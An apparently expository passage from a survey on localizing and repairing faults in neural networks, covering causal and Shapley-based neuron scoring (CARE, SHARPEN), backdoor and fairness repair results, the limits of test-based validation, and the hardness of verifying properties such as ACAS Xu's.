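A neuron's effect depends on the neurons that follow it, which is a reason to look for suspicious groups of neurons. In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) look for suspicious paths through the network. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the network's score for a class backwards, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its activation times its weight. Only the most relevant neurons in each layer enter the four counts, and the most suspicious of these form a path. Like DeepFault, the method generates failing inputs but does not repair the network. They compared the two methods on a CIFAR-10 network of the same design as DeepFault's largest, using Tarantula and ten neurons. The network's accuracy was 41% on images altered by the path method and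 93% on those altered by DeepFault. Eniser and colleagues had reported just over 60% for DeepFault in this setting, so DeepFault's results seem to depend heavily on details of the set-up. The path method also altered the images more, at least for digits, which may account for part of its advantage.

*ArchRepair* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) ranks blocks, which are groups of consecutive layers. Plain Tarantula scores selected different blocks depending on how many failing images were used. Qi and colleagues therefore multiplied each neuron's score by a factor that depends on how far its gradient is from the average, and chose the block with the most high-scoring neurons. This gave much more stable results. On an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, Tarantula alone selected block 1 and the combined score selected block 4. They then repaired each block in turn by retraining it and letting a search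 program rearrange its layers. Accuracy was 85.0% before the repair, 85.4% after repairing block 1, and 88.3% after repairing block 4. The block selected by the combined score was also the best one to repair in their three other comparisons, which covered a second network and a second set of images. This is better evidence than the results of DeepFault or the path method, because it measures whether the suspected part is a good place for a repair. However, it supports combining activation counts with gradients, and the result on the 18-layer network is evidence against using activation counts alone.

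### Why an active neuron may not be responsible

A neuron's score depends on the test inputs. If the passing input in the small network is 2.2 instead of 1.8, h3 is on in both the passing and the failing run, and Tarantula no longer distinguishes it from h1 and h2. A larger test set doesn't necessarily help. Of the six evenly spaced inputs 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75, the network fails on 0.75, 1.25 and 2.75, and Tarantula gives all three neurons a score of 0.5. Ochiai ranks h1 first, but only because h1 is on for every input.

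A neuron can also get the highest possible score without affecting the output. For example, we could add a fourth neuron, ReLU(x − 2.4), to the small network and give it an output weight of 0. It is on at 3 and off at both 1.8 and 2.2, so it scores 1 on both formulas whichever passing input we use. Changing its input weight or bias could not repair anything, because its output weight multiplies its activation by zero.

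Statisticians call this problem confounding. *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques* (2021) defines it as bias from a variable that causes both the supposed cause and the outcome. Here that variable is the input, because a value near 3 switches on the fourth neuron and also makes the output negative. Confounding also affects software debugging, and *ACDC* (2017) suggests that it may explain why early methods based on correlation blamed so much code that was not at fault. Baah, Podgurski and Harrold showed that causal inference can reduce this bias in the scores, according to the review *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering* (2022).

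Sun and colleagues try to separate neurons that are merely active from those that produce the error. They estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output. The useless fourth neuron would score zero. In their backdoor experiments, they compared these contributions in the attacked network and a clean version from before the attack, and selected the neurons with the largest differences. Adjusting those neurons reduced the success rate of backdoors in a CIFAR-10 network by about 99% on average, while accuracy fell by about 1%. However, an owner who still has the clean version could go back to it instead of repairing the attacked network.

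Debuggers often have to estimate causes from records of past runs. In a neural network, they can test a cause more directly by setting one neuron to a chosen value, keeping the input the same, and seeing whether the output changes.

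## Finding neurons by intervening on them

The simplest intervention is to switch a neuron off. The small network fails at x = 3, where f(3) = −1 and the property requires at least 0. Keeping the input at 3 and setting each neuron's activation to zero in turn gives these results:

| Neuron set to zero | f(3) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 5 | +6 |
| h2 | −9 | −8 |
| h3 | 3 | +4 |

h1 gets the most blame, because removing it raises the output the most. h2 has the largest effect, but it holds the output up, and without it the failure would be much worse. The sizes 6, 8 and 4 are the same as Arachne's forward impacts for the three output weights. Arachne ignores the signs, which is why h2 came first on that score.

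### A network as a causal model

A structural causal model consists of variables, equations that compute each variable from its causes, and outside factors that the model does not explain. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) treats a trained network as a model of this kind. Each neuron is a variable, and its causes are the neurons in the previous layer. The outside factors are whatever produced the input, such as the scene in front of a camera. In most sciences, researchers have to estimate the equations, but in a network they can read them directly.

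The notation do(h = β) means replacing the equation of neuron h with the constant β and recomputing everything that depends on h. This differs from selecting the inputs on which h happens to equal β. In the small network, h2 is zero on every input up to 1, so selecting inputs where h2 = 0 also selects small values of x. With do(h2 = 0), x can take any value, which removes the confounding described in the previous section.

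Chattopadhyay and colleagues used this to measure how much each input feature matters. Their average causal effect is

ACE = E[y | do(x_i = α)] − baseline

where E[y | do(x_i = α)] is the average output when feature i is held at α and the other features vary as they do in the data. The baseline is the mean of this average over all the values that α could take.

In one experiment they trained a small network to classify sequences in which, by design, only the first three values matter. Their method gave the third value a score of zero, which looked like a mistake, while integrated gradients, a well-known gradient method, gave it a positive score. They then replaced each of the three values with random noise in a million test sequences. This changed 1,956 predictions for the first value, 9 for the second and none for the third. The network had learned to classify the sequences without the third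 value, so the score of zero was correct.

### How CARE chooses neurons

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, apply the same idea to hidden neurons. Their tool, CARE, gives each hidden neuron h the score

E[y | do(h = β)]

where y is now a measure of misbehaviour. CARE draws sample inputs, holds h at β, runs the network on each input and averages y. The choice of y depends on the problem:

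| Problem | y |
|---|---|
| Unfairness | Difference in the score of the favourable class between two inputs that differ only in a protected feature, such as gender |
| Backdoor | Score of the class that the attacker wants |
| Broken safety rule | Score of the desired class |

The last choice makes sense because Sun and colleagues tested safety rules on ACAS Xu, which selects the advisory with the lowest score. A high score for the desired class is therefore bad.

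CARE repeats this for every hidden neuron and keeps the 10% with the highest scores. One of the test networks uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Scoring its neurons took two minutes and about 12,400 samples, and CARE selected 13 neurons.

CARE's formula has no baseline, and Sun and colleagues give no rule for choosing β. Both omissions matter in the small network. Take the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let y be the amount by which f(x) falls short of zero. Without any intervention, y averages 0.5. The table shows the average when one neuron is held at zero, or at its mean activation over the four inputs:

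| Neuron held | Average y, held at 0 | Average y, held at its mean |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 | 3.25 | 1.5 |
| h3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Holding h1 at zero removes the misbehaviour, but holding h1 at its mean of 1.5 doubles the misbehaviour. h2 has the highest average in both columns, so CARE would rank it first, even though h2 keeps the output up. Its high average at β = 0 shows only that the network does worse without it. To tell a harmful neuron from a helpful one, we have to compare each average with 0.5, the network's score without intervention.

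Interventions can also put a network into states that no input produces. Setting h1 to zero at x = 3 leaves h2 at 2, but the only input that makes h2 equal 2 is x = 3, which also makes h1 equal 3. In this case the intervention still suggests a repair, because changing the output weight on h1 to 0 has the same effect as holding h1 at zero. The output is then at least 1 for every x from 0 to 3, so the property holds. But the patch also changes outputs that were already acceptable. For example, f(2) rises from 1 to 5.

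### CARE's search and its results

CARE searches for new weights for the selected neurons by particle swarm optimisation, as the first version of Arachne did. It uses 20 candidates and at most 100 rounds, and tries to make the following number as small as possible:

fitness = (1 − α) · UB + α · (1 − accuracy)

UB stands for undesirable behaviour. For fairness, it is the share of input pairs for which changing the protected feature changes the prediction. For backdoors, it is the attack success rate, the share of triggered images that the network puts in the attacker's class. α sets the importance of accuracy. At α = 0.8, losing one percentage point of accuracy cancels out a four-point reduction in undesirable behaviour. Sun and colleagues set α separately for each task, from 0.1 to 0.8.

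They tested fairness on networks trained on three tables of personal records. The measure was the largest gap between groups in the probability of a favourable prediction:

| Data | Protected feature | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Race | 4.31% | 1.19% | 88% → 85% |
| Census | Age | 3.31% | 2.30% | 88% → 86% |
| Census | Gender | 1.30% | 0.70% | 88% → 86% |
| Credit | Age | 6.59% | 0.05% | 100% → 100% |
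| Credit | Gender | 5.24% | 3.74% | 100% → 100% |
| Bank marketing | Age | 5.44% | 0.28% | 92% → 91% |

The gap shrank by 61.9% on average. Sun and colleagues write that CARE repaired all the networks, but three of the six gaps are still above the 1% limit they had set. They chose that limit to be strict, and all six gaps are below the 5% they consider realistic.

The backdoor results are stronger. Sun and colleagues planted a small white square as the trigger in classifiers for traffic signs, handwritten digits and clothing. CARE reduced the attack success rate from over 98% to less than 1% in each classifier, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point or rose slightly. They assumed the defender doesn't know the trigger, so they first reconstructed it from the network with an existing method. The reconstruction looks somewhat different from the real square. The success rates are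 for the reconstructed trigger, so they don't show how often the real one still works.

Sun and colleagues also compared CARE with NNrepair on two networks from NNrepair's own experiments. On average, CARE reduced the attack success rate by 99.9%, while NNrepair reduced it by 19.3%. Accuracy fell by 1.5% with CARE and 5.9% with NNrepair. One likely reason is that CARE can change several layers at once, while NNrepair changes only one. But the attack success rate is a lenient measure, because it also falls when the network classifies a triggered image as another wrong class instead of the attacker's. Usman and colleagues had measured NNrepair by accuracy on triggered images, which rises only if the network classifies more of them correctly.

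A later test shows that CARE doesn't always work on larger networks. In their 2026 paper on Shapley-guided repair, the other Sun and colleagues ran CARE on VGG16, a large image classifier, with three kinds of backdoor. It took about eleven hours and reduced the attack success rate by less than 2% each time. On two other networks, it took less than ten minutes and reduced the rate by 83% to 100%.

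### Do gradients show only correlation?

The CARE paper rejects using gradients to find faulty neurons because gradients rest on "statistical correlations". *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (Vares and Johnson, 2025), a short survey of the field, makes the same criticism of conventional repair in general.

For gradients, the criticism is mistaken, and the paper that CARE's causal model comes from shows why. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the individual causal effect as the change in the output for one input u when a neuron is set to α:

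y(u, with x_i = α) − y(u)

If α is the neuron's current value plus ε, the effect divided by ε approaches the derivative of the output with respect to that neuron as ε shrinks to zero. A gradient is therefore the effect of a very small intervention. The rest of the computation stays fixed, so a third factor can't explain the result, as it could in an estimate from data.

The difference is the size of the change. As with patches to weights, small and large changes lead to different conclusions only when a ReLU in a later layer switches on or off, which happens very often in a deep network. CARE also averages over many inputs, but one can average gradients too.

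Sun and colleagues ran CARE's search on neurons selected by gradient. On the three backdoored networks, this reduced the attack success rate by 2%, 11% and 70%, far less than CARE achieved. On the fairness tasks, the gap shrank by 73.6% on average, more than with CARE, but accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points, compared with less than 2 points with CARE.

The backdoor results suggest that large interventions locate this kind of fault better than small ones. The fairness comparison is harder to interpret, because the gradient method used gradients of the favourable class's score, whereas CARE measured each neuron's effect on the difference between groups. Sun and colleagues also chose the values of α based on CARE's results, then used the same values for the gradient method.

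### When two neurons share a fault

Switching off one neuron at a time can miss a fault completely. Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, and the amount of misbehaviour is

min(1, a + b)

with a = b = 1. The misbehaviour is then 1. Switching off either neuron leaves it at 1, because the other is enough to cause it. The gradient is zero as well, since the sum is 2 and small changes don't bring it below 1. Yet switching off both neurons removes the misbehaviour. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a network like this to show that both kinds of test can overlook something important.

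Switching off neurons one at a time can also assign too much blame. If the misbehaviour is min(a, b), it needs both neurons, so switching off either one removes it. Each neuron is then blamed for all of it, so the total blame is twice the misbehaviour.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, handles both cases. It was developed to divide a group's earnings fairly among members who depend on each other. Start with all neurons off and switch them on one at a time. Each neuron receives the change in misbehaviour that occurs when it comes on, averaged over every possible order. If V(S) is the misbehaviour when only the neurons in the set S are on, and there are n neurons, the score of neuron i is

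φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

with the sum taken over every set S of other neurons. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the neurons in S come before i.

With min(1, a + b), whichever neuron turns on first adds 1 and the second adds nothing. Each neuron is first in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2. With min(a, b), the first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each again scores 1/2. In both cases the two scores add up to the whole misbehaviour.

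### Shapley scores in practice

The formula needs a meaning for "off". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, point out that for a linear function the Shapley value is simply the weight multiplied by the difference between the current value and a reference value. This applies to the last layer of the small network. At x = 3, the contributions to the output are:

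| Reference activations | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | −6 | +8 | −4 |
| Means over x = 0, 1, 2, 3 | −3 | +5 | −3 |
| Activations at x = 2 | −2 | +4 | −4 |

With zero as the reference, h1 gets the most blame, as before. With the means, h1 and h3 get equal blame. With the passing input 2 as the reference, h3 gets the most, and changing its output weight removes this failure without changing the output for any x up to 2. None of the rows is wrong, and the last one explains why the network fails at 3 but not at 2, which is often what someone repairing a network wants to know.

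The scores can't be calculated exactly for a large network, because the number of sets doubles with every extra neuron. With only 20 neurons, there are more than 500,000 sets for each. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) therefore estimate the scores by turning neurons off in random orders. They turn a neuron off by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images, which keeps the overall level of the signal normal. They stop following an order once so many neurons are off that the network no longer works, and they use most of the computation on neurons whose place in the top 100 is uncertain. Each of these two shortcuts made the calculation roughly ten times faster.

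They applied this to the filters in image classifiers. A filter is a neuron that the network applies with the same weights at every position in the image. In one classifier with 17,216 filters, switching off the 20 with the highest scores for accuracy reduced its accuracy from 74% to 8%.

Ghorbani and Zou then used the scores to repair networks by removing harmful filters. A network that classified faces by gender was right for only 54.7% of Black women in a test collection balanced by race and gender. Removing the filters that most reduced accuracy on this collection raised the figure to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Choosing filters by a gradient-based score instead raised average accuracy to only 88.7% and required removing 105 filters, many more than the Shapley method did. In another experiment, they removed the 16 filters that contributed most to adversarial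 attacks. The attacks' success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 74% to 67%. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the change can design new images that fool the network.

### SHARPEN

SHARPEN, a tool that the second group of Sun and colleagues presented in April 2026, combines Shapley scores with a search for new weights. It approximates the scores with Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee developed from the work of Shrikumar and colleagues. Deep SHAP makes one backward pass through the network, as a gradient calculation does, but at each ReLU it uses the change in output divided by the change in input, both measured from a reference, in place of the derivative.

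For the shared fault above, a network can calculate min(1, a + b) as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). As a and b go from 0 to 1, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is 1/2, whereas the gradient at a = b = 1 is zero, so using the ratio gives each neuron the correct score of 1/2.

The approximation isn't always this good. Shrikumar and colleagues found that the ratio rule fails for min(a, b). If a = 2 and b = 1, it gives all the credit to b, though the exact Shapley values are equal. They proposed a more elaborate rule to correct this. Deep SHAP applies the simple ratio to a single ReLU, so it can fail in the same way. Lundberg and Lee describe Deep SHAP's starting point as exact only when the inputs are independent and the network is linear.

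SHARPEN first scores layers, then the neurons within the most suspicious layers. For backdoors, a neuron's score is the size of the difference between its contributions in the attacked and clean networks, and a layer's score is the average over its neurons. For other faults, where there is no clean version, SHARPEN compares inputs that violate the property with inputs that don't. In a test of different numbers of neurons, selecting the top 20 worked best. Selecting fewer missed some neurons that needed repair, and selecting more made the search harder.

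The search, called CMA-ES, needs no gradients. It draws random changes to the selected weights from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them, and moves the distribution towards the best. It also adjusts the distribution's shape, so if good patches tend to raise two weights together, later candidates will too. The search minimises a combination of the violation of the property, the loss of accuracy, the distance of the activations from normal ones, and the size of the change.

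On a traffic-sign classifier, SHARPEN reduced the success of three backdoor attacks by 99.97% on average and raised accuracy by 4.67%. On VGG16, where CARE had failed, it reduced attack success by between 87% and nearly 100%. The repair with the largest reduction lowered accuracy by 11.3%, and the other two lowered it by less than 3%. Each repair took about three minutes. On income and credit data, SHARPEN reduced unfairness by 78% on average and accuracy by 1.84%. The next-best tool, which freezes the outputs of suspicious neurons, reduced unfairness by 68% and accuracy by 3.97%.

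Sun and colleagues combine the two effects in one score, the change in accuracy minus the change in the fault. Their largest lead in backdoor removal is 10.56 points over INNER, on the traffic-sign classifier. Chen, Zhou and colleagues developed INNER in *Interpretability Based Neural Network Repair* (2024). It estimates each neuron's contribution to the fault with a probe, usually a small model trained to read information from activations. Chen and colleagues report that other repair methods also improve when they use the neurons INNER selects.

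The size of that lead is doubtful. INNER's average includes a 19.86% rise in accuracy on a network that started at 86.89%, which would put the network's accuracy above 100%. If the true figure is lower, INNER did worse than reported, and the closest competitor on this network is probably CARE, which scored 90.1 against SHARPEN's 104.6.

SHARPEN also reduced the success of adversarial images by 95% on one network and 99.8% on another, while lowering accuracy by less than 1%. Sun and colleagues generated images that fooled the original network, used some for the repair and kept the rest for testing. The test therefore shows whether the old attack still works, but not whether an attacker could fool the repaired network with new images, which Ghorbani and Zou had warned about for their own repair.

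## The argument that passing tests does not establish the property

Arachne, NNrepair, CARE and SHARPEN choose weights in different ways, but their makers all judge the patched network by running it on a finite set of inputs. That is enough for a point repair, provided the tests include every input on the list. It is not enough for a region repair, for reasons that build on each other:

1. A property covers every input in its input set, so a single counterexample makes it false.
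2. The fitness function scores each candidate patch on a finite sample, and no other input affects the score.
3. The search may end before the patch works even on that sample, because it runs out of rounds or stops improving.
4. Inputs outside the sample pass through the same weights, so the patch also changes outputs that nobody has checked.

In *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) object to both retraining and Arachne because neither guarantees a correct network. Sun and colleagues make the same objection to retraining when they introduce CARE, although the objection applies to CARE too.

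### A patch that passes every test

The small network should satisfy f(x) ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 3. Suppose its owner knows only about the failure at x = 3 and tests patches on the inputs 0, 1.8 and 3. Raising the output weight on h1 from −2 to −5/3 brings f(3) up to 0. The other two inputs also pass, with f(0) = 1 and f(1.8) = 1.2, so the loss on the sample is zero and the search ends.

The property still doesn't hold. On the first linear region the output is now 1 − 5x/3, which is negative once x passes 0.6. On the second the output is 7x/3 − 3, which is negative until x reaches 9/7, or about 1.29. At x = 1 the output is −2/3. The patch has reduced the violation from half of the interval to 23%.

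The weight on h1 was a sound choice for the repair, because the property holds for every x from 0 to 3 if this weight is −1 or higher. The search stopped at −5/3 because that value passed the acceptance test. A test at x = 1 would have exposed the problem, but someone who has seen only the failure at x = 3 has no particular reason to include it.

With two weights to change, a patch can pass the tests and do new damage. For the failure at x = 3, the first version of Arachne would select the output weights on h1 and h2. Here are three patches it might find:

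| Weight on h1 | Weight on h2 | f(0) | f(1.8) | f(3) | Where f is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5/3 | 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 to 1.29 |
| −1 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 | nowhere |
| −3 | 6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.33 to 1.67 |

All three have zero loss on the sample, but only the second satisfies the property. The third breaks inputs that the original network got right, changing both f(0.4) and f(1.6) from 0.2 to −0.2.

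Even with better localisation, passing tests would not prove the property. A repair method can use localisation and still provide a guarantee. Dong and colleagues also choose neurons by their gradients, but they accept a change only when a verifier has proved the property.

### CARE on the collision avoidance networks

Sun and colleagues write that a system such as ACAS Xu must satisfy its safety properties "strictly", but the definition they work with is looser. They define the violation rate as

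VR = P(f(x) breaks the property | x in X)

and call a network violation-free if this rate is below a chosen threshold. A network with known counterexamples can therefore count as violation-free. During the search, CARE estimates the rate on a large random sample. It stops early when the network passes the check or when ten rounds in a row bring no improvement.

They repaired three ACAS Xu networks, each of which broke one property. To evaluate each repair, they drew 10,000 inputs on which the original network broke the property and 10,000 on which it behaved correctly:

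| Property | Violation rate on old counterexamples, before | After | Violation rate on previously correct inputs, after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.0065 | 0.0 | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3 minutes |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 0.0 | 5 minutes |

These are excellent test results, but they depended on which neurons were chosen. More than 99% of the counterexamples to property 8 remained when Sun and colleagues selected neurons by gradient instead, and 43% remained when the search, given the same amount of time, could change every weight.

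The results are much weaker evidence about the properties. A rate of 0.0065 means about 65 of the 10,000 old counterexamples still break property 8, so the property is false for the repaired network. Property 7 is also false, since its rate is 0.0001. These rates are averages over five runs, so they show only that at least one run left counterexamples. The rate of zero for property 2 doesn't settle whether that property holds, because the repaired network may fail on untested inputs.

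None of these rates is the overall failure rate of a repaired network, because each describes only one of two groups. If p is the share of the input set on which the original network failed, the overall rate is

p · (rate on old counterexamples) + (1 − p) · (rate on previously correct inputs)

The share of inputs on which the network failed before repair, p, can be substantial. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that another ACAS Xu network breaks property 2 on at least 2.35% of its input set. If p were also 2.35% for property 8, and the repair had broken nothing, a failure rate of 0.0065 on the old counterexamples would mean an overall failure rate of about 0.015%, or one input in 6,500.

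Random testing does have an advantage when a property is false. Katz and colleagues ran out of time on property 7 without finding a proof or a counterexample, whereas Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 counterexamples to it by sampling.

### Repairs that fail on their own inputs

Ma and colleagues found that repair tools often finish without correcting the inputs they were given. They tested the tools on image classifiers with backdoors, in 24 settings that combined two kinds of network, four image collections and three attacks. In each setting, the tools had to correct 50 images with the attacker's trigger. I-REPAIR, which selects weights by gradient and fine-tunes them, also received clean images amounting to 1% of the training data.

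I-REPAIR corrected all 50 images in one of the 24 settings and none of them in five. In half of the settings it corrected nine or fewer. On average, it corrected 59% of the images when the attack used a white square as its trigger, but only 11% for an attack called Blend. SEAM, a tool that tries to make a network unlearn its backdoor, corrected between 12% and 98% of the images, depending on the setting.

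Ma and colleagues developed a rival method, ProRepair, and ran these tests themselves, so I-REPAIR might do better if its own developers ran it. It also did better in four other settings with two other attacks, correcting between 52% and 100% of the images. The requirement was strict, since the network had to output the true class and not merely ignore the trigger. Still, a user who assumes that I-REPAIR has corrected the listed images will often be wrong, and can check with little computation by running the network on them.

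Repairs that worked on the listed images also often failed on others. I-REPAIR corrected all 50 listed images in only one setting, a traffic-sign classifier, and the repaired network was right on only 67% of other images with the same trigger. On the same kind of network with a different attack, I-REPAIR corrected 98% of the listed images, but the network was right on only 43% of the others.

### What a clean sample can support

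A test without failures is still evidence, and one can calculate how strong it is. Suppose a network fails on a share p of inputs, and someone tests it on n inputs drawn independently. The chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a repaired network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that it passes n tests drawn independently at random from those inputs is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. For 10,000 tests, the limit is about 0.03%.

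The tests must be ones that the search did not use to choose the patch. CARE's search scores up to 2,000 candidates, 20 in each of 100 rounds. Suppose every candidate breaks the property on 0.5% of inputs, and the search scores them all on the same 1,000 inputs. Each candidate then has a 0.7% chance of passing every test, so on average about 13 of the 2,000 would pass them all. Anyone who applied the formula to one of these would conclude that its failure rate was below 0.3%, when it is 0.5%.

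The limit also applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. With the weight on h1 at −5/3, the small network fails on 23% of inputs drawn uniformly from 0 to 3. It never fails if the inputs in use all lie between 1.5 and 3, but it fails nearly every time if they cluster around 1.

A violation can matter even when the failure rate is very small. Suppose a network violates property 8 on one millionth of the box of sensor readings. A uniform sample of 10,000 readings has about a 1% chance of including any of the violations. But if the violations fill a smaller box with the same proportions, that box spans about 6% of the range of each of the five inputs. For property 8, that is 3,800 feet of distance, almost 3 degrees in the angle to the intruder, 0.7 degrees of heading, and 38 feet per second in each aircraft's speed. Two aircraft could remain in that region for some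 time.

Before ACAS Xu used neural networks, methods for certifying such systems included testing them in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient for networks, whose inputs vary continuously. As a rough guide, there is a 22% chance that all 1.5 million uniform samples would miss the pocket described above.

A more precise statement is possible if the tester records the outputs and not only whether they passed. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use a result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. Take the lowest output among n random inputs. With confidence ψ, at least a share R of all inputs have outputs no lower than this, provided that

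n ≥ ln(1 − ψ) / ln(R)

n has to be about 4,600 for 99% confidence about 99.9% of inputs. The result does not limit how low the remaining 0.1% can go, so Marzari and colleagues also use the statistics of extreme values to bound the size of the error.

### Searching for counterexamples

An adversarial attack starts from an input and follows the gradient towards outputs that break the property. This usually finds counterexamples much faster than random sampling, but it can also miss counterexamples that exist.

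Zhou, Shen and colleagues showed in *SoundnessBench* (2024) that a network can pass tests and still violate the property. To catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof, they trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs by a narrow margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. They then attacked the networks with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with a second program that combines several kinds of attack. They kept only the chosen inputs that both had missed, which left 206. In the two networks they examined more closely, these inputs lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly, while the property allowed each input value to vary by 0.2 or 0.5 in either direction.

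Zhou and colleagues show that a strong attack can fail to find any counterexample in a network that breaks the property. They created these counterexamples on purpose, so their work doesn't show how common hidden counterexamples are in ordinary networks. But a repair tool that trains a network against the same attack it later uses as a test might produce a similar result by accident.

### Why infinite input sets are hard to check

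Finitely many tests can sometimes prove a property, if we also know something about the inputs in between. Suppose the patch sets the weight on h1 in the small network to 0. The output then can't change by more than 4 per unit of x, because the remaining output weights are 4 and −4 and the slope of each ReLU is between 0 and 1. At the seven inputs 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 3, the output is at least 1. Every other input is within 0.25 of one of these, so its output is at least 1 − 4 · 0.25 = 0, which proves the property.

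The method is impractical for larger networks. The limit on the slope usually grows with every layer, so the test points must be closer together. Their number also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid with 100 values per input has 10 billion points for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. For the 784 pixels of a small handwritten-digit image, it has 10 to the power of 1,568. Testing only the corners of the input set can miss a fault. In the small network, the corners are 0 and 3, and both pass with the faulty weight of −5/3.

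One can also check the property exactly using the network's linear regions. The small network has only three, with ends at 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the property holds if it holds at those four points. This check takes four evaluations and would have rejected the faulty patch, which violates the property at x = 1. But a network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, which is about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network.

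Most of these patterns never occur, and a good verifier can rule out many at once. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons into on and off cases often determined the state of all the others. Still, Reluplex took about 110 hours in total to prove property 1 for 41 of the networks, and it timed out on the other four.

Theory also gives a reason to expect difficulty. In 2017 Katz and colleagues argued that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and the evidence is the counterexample. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known algorithm solves every case of one in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

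Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the proof and closed them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). Katz and colleagues had reasoned that one could guess a counterexample and run the network on it, but they had not shown that a counterexample with a short enough description always exists. A real number can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange guess the activation pattern instead. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can find a counterexample with that pattern or show that there is none. The problem is therefore hard because of the number of possible patterns.

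They also repaired the other half of the proof, which translates a known NP-complete problem from logic into a network. The verification problem remains NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, but this helps little with networks that have thousands of them.

NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and practical ones can be much easier, as the fast results on ACAS Xu in recent competitions show. But practical cases can also be hard. Zhou and colleagues also included properties without planted counterexamples. On their simplest convolutional networks, which have at most 75 inputs, no verifier proved more than 48% of these properties within 100 seconds each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* still describes verification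 as an open problem. The vision transformers in the competition's benchmarks have only two or three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify.

The competition's rules reflect the difference between refuting a property and proving it. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. They have no equally simple way to check a reported proof. Verifiers gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

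### When a low failure rate is enough

Many users don't need a property to hold without exception. An image classifier makes mistakes anyway, and a patch that halves a dangerous kind of error is useful even without proof that the error can never occur. Marzari and colleagues argue that exact verification can be too strict for such cases, because it rejects a whole region over a single bad input and doesn't distinguish a rare failure from a large unsafe area. Their method gives up a little certainty. At a confidence of at least 99%, it certified classifiers against input changes up to 3.62 times as large as exact methods could.

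Knowing the failure rate can also be more useful than knowing that a counterexample exists. For the ACAS Xu network that breaks property 2 on at least 2.35% of its inputs, an ordinary verifier would return one counterexample and stop. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* proposes counting the violations instead. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes how to prove lower and upper bounds on the probability that a random input breaks property 2. These bounds have no sampling error, but they assume that every input in the box is equally likely.

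This is a good defence of heuristic repair when the inputs in use resemble the test inputs and an occasional failure does little harm. It is much weaker against an attacker, who can look for inputs that make the network fail and use only those. It is also weaker when failures cluster. Successive sensor readings in flight are similar, so an aircraft that receives one wrong advisory is likely to receive more.

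The required failure rate may also be very low. To be 95% confident that a network fails less than once in a billion inputs, a tester needs about three billion tests without a failure, and a new set for every new patch. A computer can run a network as small as those of ACAS Xu that many times, but it is harder to draw three billion inputs that reflect real encounters, including the rare ones in which a collision is possible.

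## Repair with proof by linear programming

A verifier takes a fixed network and searches for an input that breaks a property. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) instead fixed a list of inputs and searched for the smallest change to the weights that corrects the network's outputs on all of them.

They allowed changes to only one layer so that the activations entering it are known for each input, as in NNrepair. If that layer is the output layer, no ReLU follows it, so any linear requirement on the output becomes a linear inequality in the weight changes. Linear programming can then find changes that satisfy all the inequalities and minimize a linear quantity, such as the size of the patch.

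This is a point repair with proof. To cover a region, we need a way to replace infinitely many inputs by a finite list.

### From regions to corners

Let the output weights and the output bias of the small network be unknown:

f(x) = b + w1·ReLU(x) + w2·ReLU(x − 1) + w3·ReLU(x − 2)

None of these four numbers affects when a neuron switches on, so whatever values we choose, the bends in f stay at 1 and 2, and f is a straight line on each of the three stretches between 0 and 3.

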